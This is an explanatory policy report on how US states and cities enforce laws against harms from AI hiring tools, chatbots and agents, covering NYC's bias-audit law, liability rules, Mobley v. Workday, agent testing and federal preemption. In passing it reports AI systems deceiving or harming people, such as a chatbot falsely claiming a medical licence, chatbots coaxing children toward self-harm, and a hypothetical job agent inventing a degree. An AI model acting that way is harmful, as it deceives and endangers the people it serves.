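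DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

DCWP's choice of companies was a bigger limitation. All 32 came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so DCWP could learn nothing about companies that had ignored the law completely.

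Finding the rest requires someone who can demand records. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The auditors suggested starting with companies named in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints about hiring software.

### What DCWP agreed to change

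DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since it had hardly looked for violations. The second is more convincing, because the city had created a new, technical duty without paying for the staff to enforce it.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found the repeated results.

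| DCWP agreed to | DCWP declined to |
|---|---|
| Explain more clearly how to complain, and train staff to pass complaints on | Research why it gets so few complaints |
| Track each complaint from arrival to outcome | Set up a process to find violations without a complaint |
| Check whether employers renew their audits every year | Fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors found |
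| Consult the city's technology office, interview employers and watch demonstrations of tools | |

The changes should help people who already suspect a violation, but they do little about employers that publish nothing, because DCWP would still wait for someone to report them.

### The department in 2026

Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. These added resources weaken the department's earlier argument that it could not afford to look for violations.

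Levine's plan for AI relies on enforcing existing laws and making it easier for the city to challenge technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale includes algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But many of the department's newest measures concern shoppers, including proposed rules on hidden fees and customer-service chatbots, and support for a ban on personalised pricing, which the City Council has passed. A bill that Levine supports would let the department act faster against unconscionable treatment of consumers, but it would not help rejected job applicants.

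The department has shown little public sign of changing how it handles Local Law 144 itself. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered the original rule and the answers to common questions from June 2023. The page listed the violations people could report and linked to an online form, but listed no penalties or settlements. The state auditors had found that enforcement actions were rare up to mid-2025, and that DCWP had not checked whether the employers involved fixed the problems.

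The law also appears unchanged since the Council passed it in 2021. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cited it as the city's measure against discrimination by hiring tools. The narrow definition of a covered tool is in DCWP's rules, so Levine could propose a broader one without waiting for the Council. A pass mark or a fine on vendors would probably need new legislation.

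### Who deals with discrimination

DCWP checks whether an employer has done the audit, published it and told applicants. If the employer in the earlier example publishes its 0.75 and sends the notices, DCWP has no case, even if the software is rejecting women illegally.

The New York City Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination by hiring tools under the city's Human Rights Law. Local Law 144 states that it does not limit the commission's powers or an applicant's right to sue. A woman rejected by the software could take the published ratio to the commission as a starting point, but she would then need the employer's own figures, especially if the audit pooled data from other companies.

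DCWP's policy is to refer any discrimination claim it receives to the commission. There appears to be no public count of these referrals. The lost calls to 311 suggest that some claims may never have reached DCWP.

The policy also depends on someone making a claim. The law does not require DCWP to tell the commission about a published ratio of 0.5, which is not itself a claim. Employers do not file their audits with either agency, and DCWP keeps no public collection of them, so the commission's staff would have to search company websites one by one, as the Cornell students did. Gerchick and colleagues, who spent hundreds of hours on their own search, recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency and that the agency publish them in one place. The commission could then look for the lowest ratios and open its own investigations.

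## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts on its own?

A company that uses an AI agent with the public is generally responsible for what the agent does, and a few states have barred companies from blaming the software. It is less clear whether the vendor that built the agent is also responsible. A federal lawsuit against the hiring-software company Workday may settle part of that question. A consumer whose own shopping agent buys the wrong thing will usually have to pay for it. As of December 2026, no state body appears to have brought a case over actions taken by an AI agent, as opposed to software that talked to people or scored them.

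### Agents for businesses and agents for consumers

State and city regulators can police an AI agent much more easily when a business uses it than when a consumer does, because most of their laws concern how businesses treat people. A business might use an agent to rent out apartments, collect debts or handle complaints, while a consumer might use one to shop, apply for jobs or negotiate a bill.

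| Agent's task | Whom it works for | Who can act if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letting apartments | Landlord | Civil rights agency; AG; real estate commission, if a broker runs it |
| Collecting debts | Lender or debt collector | AG; the state body that licenses collectors, where there is one; in New York City, the consumer department |
| Handling refunds and cancellations | Retailer | AG; city consumer agency |
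| Shopping, or applying for jobs and homes | Consumer | AG, against the company that sells the agent |
| Choosing an insurance policy | Consumer | Insurance department, if the seller is doing a licensed broker's work; AG |

An AI agent that collects debts can do harm without lying. In many states, a small payment on an old debt restarts the period in which the collector can sue. An agent that persuades someone to pay $20 might revive a $5,000 debt that the collector could no longer take to court. A state attorney general can treat the agent's call as if a human collector had made it.

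When a consumer's own agent causes harm, the AG has to pursue the company that sold it. Suppose a job-search agent adds a degree that the user does not have, and the employer later dismisses her for lying. The AG has a good deception case if the seller advertised that the agent used only real qualifications. If the seller made no such promise, the AG would have to argue that the product was unfair. The employer was also harmed, but it gets little help from consumer law because the applicant is not a business.

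### Laws against blaming the software

A program can't be sued or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of common law that American courts often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. Blaming the AI was therefore a weak defence even before any state banned it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

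Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill's author was thinking of cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

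The section still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and a company can use them to make much of the old argument again. Suppose a heating company's customer-service agent closes the wrong account in January and a family's pipes burst. The company cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, perhaps because the agent had handled 50,000 test calls without one like it. The family would reply that anyone who lets software close accounts should expect it to close a wrong one eventually. The case would depend on how the company had tested the agent and whether it required confirmation before a shut-off.

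California's wording also fits private lawsuits better than state enforcement, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff. When the state sues for penalties, it is the plaintiff, and it may not have suffered any harm itself.

Under the *Utah Code*, as amended in 2026, it is no defence that generative AI made the illegal statement or "undertook the violative act", a phrase that plainly covers agents. This rule applies to every statute that the state's consumer protection division enforces, but not to laws that other agencies enforce, such as most licensing and discrimination laws.

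In Connecticut, an employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated system made the decision, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* reports that the rule took effect on 1 October 2026 and that a court may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, though the rule does not require it.

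### How Colorado divides the fault

From January 2027, Colorado will also reject the use of ADMT in a consequential decision as a defence under any state or federal law. It goes further than the other three states by dividing fault between developer and deployer when such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws.

Suppose an AI leasing agent turns away Black applicants and one of them wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 70 percent at fault for how it built the agent and the landlord 30 percent at fault for ignoring complaints. The developer would owe $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. The new law does not make either company liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does. If the developer went bankrupt, as Character Technologies has, that applicant might collect only $30,000.

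A developer shares the fault only if the deployer used the product in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. That test works less well for a general office agent than for a tenant-screening score, which has one purpose. A landlord might tell an agent to clear his inbox, and the agent might reject three rental applicants in the process. The landlord never meant to use it to choose tenants, and the developer could reply that it never sold the product for that purpose. The landlord would probably be liable, since he deployed the agent and cannot use its involvement as a defence.

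The Colorado General Assembly also restricted indemnities, which are common clauses in software contracts in which one side promises to cover the other's legal losses. Colorado will void any indemnity that covers a company's own part in unlawful discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product. Without this rule, a large vendor could pass the whole cost to a landlord with 20 apartments. Both companies can still buy insurance.

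### Mobley v. Workday

Most states have no rule like Colorado's, so people who want to hold a vendor responsible have to rely on older law. Derek Mobley's lawsuit uses the legal meaning of "agent", a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. The company that supplies an AI agent may fit this definition, although the AI agent itself cannot.

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

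Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to continue on that basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the reasoning:

1. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview.
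2. An employer that hands this job to an outside company makes that company its agent.
3. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done so, and the rejection in the middle of the night suggested that no person was involved.
4. The law does not distinguish between handing the job to a person and handing it to software.

Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. But she said a company that only supplies a spreadsheet is not responsible when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40.

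One difficulty is that a legal agent acts under the control of the person it works for, but Workday's customers cannot see how its software reaches a recommendation. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a rejection or end the contract, just as a client can dismiss a lawyer without directing every argument. For Chang, what matters is how much weight the software's output carries, so a recommendation that recruiters almost never overrule counts as much as an outright rejection.

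Under the same approach, a company that publishes a free model would not be liable when an employer builds its own hiring agent on it, because the employer has not given the publisher any task. The employer would then be the only party that could be sued, which may matter more as businesses build agents from freely available parts.

Chang expects vendors and employers to allocate the cost between them through indemnity clauses, but they will have much less freedom to do so in Colorado.

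Lin's ruling does not bind other courts, but California has adopted a similar rule. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an employer's agent as anyone who carries out a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system. The state's Civil Rights Department enforces those regulations, so it could pursue a hiring vendor regardless of the outcome in Mobley.

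The case has grown but has not reached a decision on the facts. In May 2025 Lin let applicants nationwide aged 40 and over join a collective claim of age discrimination. Workday then argued, as HR Dive reports, that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts have taken. Lin disagreed. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

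In June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's challenges to an amended complaint. Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that California's discrimination laws may protect applicants in other states if the conduct came from Workday's California operations. Lin also allowed the claim that the software may use employment gaps as a stand-in for disability.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the people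 who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A more useful test would be whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others. The plaintiffs' expert could not check this because the data they obtained does not include ages.

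### Why agents strain these rules

All of these rules depend on someone being able to establish what the software did. An investigator can usually reproduce a score by entering the same data again, but an agent's replies can change with the customer's wording, the earlier conversation and chance. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund cannot show that the next customer would have been refused too, and the company can describe each mistake as a one-off. The problem is worst for disparate-impact claims, which depend on showing a policy or practice.

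A single task can also cross several licensed fields. Suppose a relocation company's agent finds a family an apartment, negotiates the rent, explains the lease, sells them renter's insurance and arranges a loan for the deposit. People doing this work might need real estate, insurance and law licences, and the lender might need one too. Each licensing body would examine its own part. If the agent steered the family towards a more expensive apartment because the insurance there paid a higher commission, the real estate commission and the insurance department might each see only part of the problem. The attorney general could look at the entire transaction, unless the state's consumer law exempts some of the companies.

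The most practical problem is missing records. An AG can demand a company's files but cannot obtain a log that nobody kept, and records of an agent's steps may be spread across several companies' systems. Colorado will require deployers to keep records of covered decisions for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance. Its examples are version numbers, lists of changes and documentation, and do not include a log of each step. The duty does not cover customer-service triage that has no real effect on who gets a home, job or other covered service.

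California's employment regulations require employers to keep an automated system's input and output data for four years. For an agent, a useful record would also include its instructions, the model version, every message and each action it took in another system. No state appears to require businesses in general to keep all of this.

### Testing an agent thousands of times

Undercover testing can make up for some of the missing records. Pennsylvania needed only one conversation to catch "Emilie" claiming a medical licence, because one false claim was enough for its case. Testing is less likely to catch a fault that appears only occasionally.

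Suppose an AI leasing agent wrongly refuses housing vouchers in 3 percent of conversations. A tester who asks once has a 97 percent chance of missing the problem. If the tester uses software to hold 100 separate conversations, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is about 95 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). With 5,000 conversations, the tester could estimate the refusal rate to within about half a percentage point. The company would then struggle to dismiss the problem as a one-off, because a steady 3 percent error rate is part of how the agent works.

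Software can also find differences that human testers would miss. In a paired test, two people with similar finances who differ only in a trait such as race ask about the same apartment. If an agent offers viewings to 60 percent of callers with typically white names and 55 percent of those with typically Black names, a tester would need about 1,500 conversations with each group to detect the gap reliably. Few agencies could pay people to do that, but a program could do it in a day.

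Testing at this scale creates problems, particularly when the agent can act. Three thousand fake bookings would fill the landlord's calendar and keep real renters out, so the program would have to stop just before each booking or cancel it immediately. The company may notice the traffic and block it, or update the agent halfway through the test. A nonprofit that tests voice agents may need consent to record the calls in states such as California. An agency could avoid some of these problems by demanding a copy of the agent to test privately, but investigative demands usually cover documents and sworn answers, and a company might contest a demand for a working system.

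Even a good test shows only how the agent treats testers. The state still needs the company's records to count the real customers the agent harmed, and that count often determines refunds and penalties.

### When a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a man tells his AI shopping agent to buy a printer for under $150 and it orders one for $450. If he had sent a human assistant, he would owe the shop nothing unless he had authorised the purchase or led the shop to believe that he had. He is worse off with the AI agent because a court is likely to treat it as his tool and the order as his own.

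The main state law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under it, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Two programs can also contract with each other, so a renter's agent and a landlord's agent could agree on a year's lease before either person had read it. The drafters foresaw that AI might let such programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law if it did. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and a similar federal law also applies there. The federal law recognises a program's contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound, which is the point a customer and a shop would be disputing.

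The uniform act lets a person cancel an order made by mistake in some cases, but the provision was written for someone who types the wrong quantity into a shop's website and gets no chance to correct it. The man with the printer didn't make that kind of mistake, and the shop probably showed a confirmation page that his agent clicked through. Ordinary contract law might help him if the shop should have realised that something was wrong, as it might with an order for 450 printers to a one-bedroom flat, but an order for one $450 printer would not look odd.

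A consumer whose AI agent gets a purchase wrong should find the shop's returns policy his best hope. He could also turn to the company that sold him the agent, but its terms probably limit what it owes him. Courts in many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so California's ban on the autonomy defence may not help him much either. If the company had advertised a spending cap that failed, he could also complain to the state attorney general. No agency enforces the uniform act, so a dispute with the shop would go to a small claims court. There appears to be no state law written specifically for mistaken purchases by a consumer's AI agent.

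### No state case yet over an agent's actions

State cases so far concern harms other than those caused by an AI agent acting on its own. Kentucky, Pennsylvania and the states suing OpenAI object mainly to what chatbots wrote and what the companies promised. Massachusetts objected to how Earnest's models scored borrowers. The voucher filter on Tenant Turner's booking platform did block people, but it followed a setting that landlords chose, and private groups brought that complaint. States could have reached small settlements or opened confidential investigations over agents without attracting attention. Utah has dealt most directly with AI that acts, but it did so by permitting Doctronic to renew prescriptions rather than by bringing a case.

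In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

States have experience with simpler software that buys things. In 2016 New York's attorney general settled with ticket brokers who used bots to buy tickets before the public could. The brokers paid for what their bots had done, but those bots did exactly what the brokers wanted.

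## How far can the federal government stop state enforcement?

Congress can override state AI laws and federal judges can strike them down, but the President cannot cancel them by executive order. As of December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law that broadly overrides them. The administration has sued, threatened to withhold money and sent Congress a proposal. Its biggest result so far is in Colorado, where a court order will probably excuse every violation in the first weeks or months of the state's new law on automated decisions. Laws that name AI are the main targets, while general consumer, licensing and civil rights laws are much harder to override.

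### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail when the two conflict. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute. Judges can also infer that Congress meant to displace state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. They do this when federal regulation of a field leaves states no room, as with nuclear safety, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one.

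Colorado will require landlords to keep records of automated decisions for three years. If a federal statute ordered them to delete screening data after one year, they could not obey both, and the federal statute would override the Colorado rule.

Courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that clear. These powers include consumer protection and professional licensing. But the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute has an explicit preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it does.

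Preemption requires a federal statute, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal officials, so it does not preempt state law by itself. Before President Trump signed an executive order on AI, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

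### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, after Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal officials these tasks:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
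- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce must deny some broadband money to states on that list, as far as the law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

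Most of the legal theories behind these tasks look weak. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, points out that the FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. An FTC policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. The FTC theory was aimed at Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, might force models to give false results. Bullock replies that the law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false outputs.

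The task force can also argue that a state law burdens trade between states too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win, holding that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favours local businesses. Supporters of preemption prefer a 1970 decision that struck down an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. Under that decision, a law fails if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Bullock doubts that judges would use this test to overrule a legislature's view of what makes its residents safer.

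The threat to funding is more serious. Bullock reports that more than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion broadband programme may not be needed for building networks, and this is the money at risk. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, and states could make similar arguments here. However, if a suit falls under the broadband statute, courts can overturn funding decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct.

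A state might win such a case and still wait years for the money. California and New York can probably afford the delay better than a poor rural state can, so the order may do more to stop new AI laws in poorer states than to end existing ones in richer states.

The order promises that the administration's proposal to Congress will not override child safety laws, but this promise does not bind the task force or the agencies that award grants. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that a second task force followed in November to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI.

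### xAI v. Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law. It argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by making developers rework their models to express views the state preferred. It also claimed that the law burdened interstate commerce and violated due process and equal protection, according to the National Law Review.

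Two weeks later the Justice Department intervened, joining the case as a party with its own complaint. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The department alleged that the law violated equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It was probably objecting in part to the law's definition of discrimination, which excluded uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

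Weiser, xAI and the department then asked the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Accounts of what they agreed differ. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The court's own order is broader. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued on 27 April, contains these terms:

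1. Weiser may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
2. This applies to the 2024 law and to any law that replaces or amends it in the same legislative session.
3. xAI must file its request, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days of the final rules.

The order does not limit this ban on enforcement to xAI, so the ban protects everyone the law covers. Because legislators passed the replacement law that same session, the ban applies to it too. Weiser's office adopted the final rules on 19 November, so xAI's deadline is about 17 December.

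The timing of the ruling matters for people in Colorado because the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the court rules on xAI's request on 1 March, the attorney general cannot act on anything that happened before 16 March, even if xAI loses. A landlord who rejected a renter in January without an explanation would have broken the law, but the attorney general, the only official who can enforce it, could not penalise him. The renter could still sue for discrimination. The judge's finding that the pause would not harm people outside the case was easier to accept in April, before the law took effect, than it will be in January.

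The judge approved a pause that Weiser had agreed to and did not rule on xAI's claims, so the pause does not mean that the law is unconstitutional. The order does not appear to cover Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act.

The claims fit the new law badly because xAI and the Justice Department attacked a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that legislators have since removed. The remaining requirements are mostly explanations, corrections and paperwork. xAI could argue that a state cannot force a developer to describe its product's risks, but courts often let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. xAI may also have to show that the law affects it, because the law exempts many general chatbots.

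The Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools, which make fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest in August 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The law regulates one harmful use of AI, so the department is evidently willing to oppose narrow laws as well as broad ones.

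### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The equal protection claim is part of a wider federal move against disparate-impact law. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. The Justice Department has since dropped its disparate-impact regulations, and HUD has proposed rescinding its disparate-impact rule for housing.

If HUD rescinds the rule, renters will lose a written federal standard and possibly HUD's support, but they can still sue because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision rests on the Fair Housing Act, which HUD cannot change. In February 2026 the Second Circuit still set out the usual three-stage test when it ruled for the screening company CoreLogic.

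States keep even more freedom when a federal agency stops bringing cases, because that does not create a law that state rules could conflict with. The Fair Housing Act also has a savings clause, which protects state laws from preemption unless they require or permit discrimination that the act forbids. New Jersey could therefore adopt rules in December 2025 that require more of landlords than the federal test does.

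The retreat still weakens the states. Massachusetts built part of its case against the student lender Earnest on a federal lending law, so a narrower federal reading of that law would undermine that claim. A state with its own ban on disparate impact in lending avoids this problem. HUD can also pressure state civil rights agencies through its certification terms, which a group of states is already challenging in court.

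The Justice Department's equal protection theory is a bigger long-term danger to state enforcement. If judges accept that a duty to avoid unequal results forces companies to treat people differently by race, they could apply the same reasoning to New Jersey's rules, which are not specific to AI. A rule that requires a landlord to consider rent payments instead of credit card debt seems safer, because the landlord applies the same criterion to everyone.

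### What the proposals in Congress would override

One version of the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have lasted ten years. According to a critical memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, it would have covered chatbots and automated decision engines, which include most of the tools state officials have acted against. Later proposals in Congress have been narrower.

| Proposal | What it would stop states doing | What it would leave them |
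|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulating AI development; unduly burdening uses of AI that would be lawful without it; penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct | General laws, including those on fraud, consumers and children; zoning; the state's own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | General laws; rules that apply after deployment |
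| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July 2026 | Putting new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports | General laws; rules for deployers and users; laws protecting minors; the state's own use of AI |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Enforcing some state AI laws, in terms not yet published | Unknown |

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the vaguest of these and could reach furthest. A landlord may generally reject an applicant without letting her appeal to a human. If he uses software to reject her, Colorado will require a human review where commercially reasonable. A company could argue that this requirement burdens the use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI, and could object to New York City's hiring audits for the same reason.

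The White House proposal's part on third parties could protect software developers. Under Colorado's new law, a developer can owe a share of the damages when a landlord uses its product to discriminate. Whether the proposal would end that liability depends on whether the discrimination counts as the landlord's conduct or the developer's own.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of their House proposals on 4 June, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have left state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots in place, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

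Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois statutes on advanced models as the targets of the bill's preemption clause.

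Under the bill, states would lose the power to write their own rules on catastrophic risk, but state attorneys general who opt in would gain access to developers' reports and the power to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day under federal law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption clause.

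In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would instead repeal Section 230, according to Alston & Bird. Repeal would help states such as Kentucky and Pennsylvania, because Character.AI could no longer use that law to blame its users.

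Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Which state tools are most exposed

| State tool | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on developing advanced models | Highest | Every proposal above would override at least some of them |
| Laws on using AI, such as Colorado's and New York City's | High | The Justice Department can sue and agencies can threaten grants, though the House bill would leave them alone |
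| Chatbot laws that protect children | Moderate | The White House says Congress should spare general child protection laws, but the task force could still sue over chatbot laws |
| Insurance rules on algorithms | Low | Under a 1945 statute, federal laws rarely override state insurance law unless they specifically concern insurance |
| General consumer, licensing and civil rights laws | Lowest | The White House and the House sponsors would keep generally applicable laws |

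A state can still lose a particular case brought under a general law. Character.AI may raise Section 230 and free speech as defences whatever statute the state uses, and federal law already bars state insurance departments from regulating many employers' health plans. The outcome could also depend on how an attorney general frames the case. The state suits that accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers look safe under the White House proposal. California's claim that OpenAI developed dangerous models is more open to attack, because OpenAI could argue that the state was using a lawsuit to regulate development.

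Pennsylvania's medical licensing suit is the hardest for the federal government to block. The state has regulated doctors for generations, and its licensing statute does not mention AI. To stop the suit, Congress would have to take the unusual step of letting software claim to hold a medical licence.

### One national standard or fifty

The best argument for a national standard is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California makes a developer change how it trains the model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they cannot vote in California. Complying with fifty sets of rules also costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. A small company that sells hiring software must already deal with New York City's audit rules and California's opt-out rules, and will soon have to deal with Colorado's rules on explanations. Each jurisdiction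 has its own test for when human involvement exempts a tool from its rules.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours preemption, blames Congress for leaving the White House to act alone. In the institute's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, he calls Congress too dysfunctional to replace a "conflicting patchwork" of state and local laws.

The states reply that no national standard exists yet to replace their laws. The White House also opposes any new federal body to regulate AI and would rely on existing agencies and industry standards. Those agencies include HUD, which wants to withdraw from regulating disparate impact. A renter in New Jersey would lose protection if Congress overrode the state's rules and left her to rely on HUD.

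States can also correct their mistakes. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that businesses considered unworkable, then replaced it before it took effect. Businesses would answer that they spent two years preparing for a law that never applied.

The two sides are closer on regulating AI models than on regulating their uses. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI development immediately. The argument for uniform rules is strong for AI development, because a model's training affects customers in every state, but much weaker for a score that helps decide who gets an apartment in Aurora. Landlords already follow different state rules on deposits, evictions and vouchers, and their software vendors already adjust for those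 differences.

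## Does overlapping enforcement leave gaps or provide useful backup?

Overlapping enforcement has helped consumers most after someone has found a problem. When the Justice Department settled with the rent-pricing company RealPage, a group of states kept suing, and renters won far more money than any government did. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general (AGs) successfully pressed for an independent privacy expert. Overlap has done much less to uncover violations, because most offices wait for the same complaints and news stories. Some of the widest gaps are in laws that only one office can enforce.

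### Gaps, duplication and conflict

A gap exists when software harms people and no official acts, either because nobody has the power or because those who have it don't use it. Duplication happens when two offices work on the same violation and the second adds nothing. Rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another.

Suppose a leasing chatbot quotes rents that leave out a mandatory fee. If the state attorney general and a city agency each investigate and demand the same refund, they duplicate work. If each assumes the other will handle it, neither acts, and renters are left with a gap in enforcement. If the city orders the landlord to delete the chat records and the state orders him to keep them, the orders conflict.

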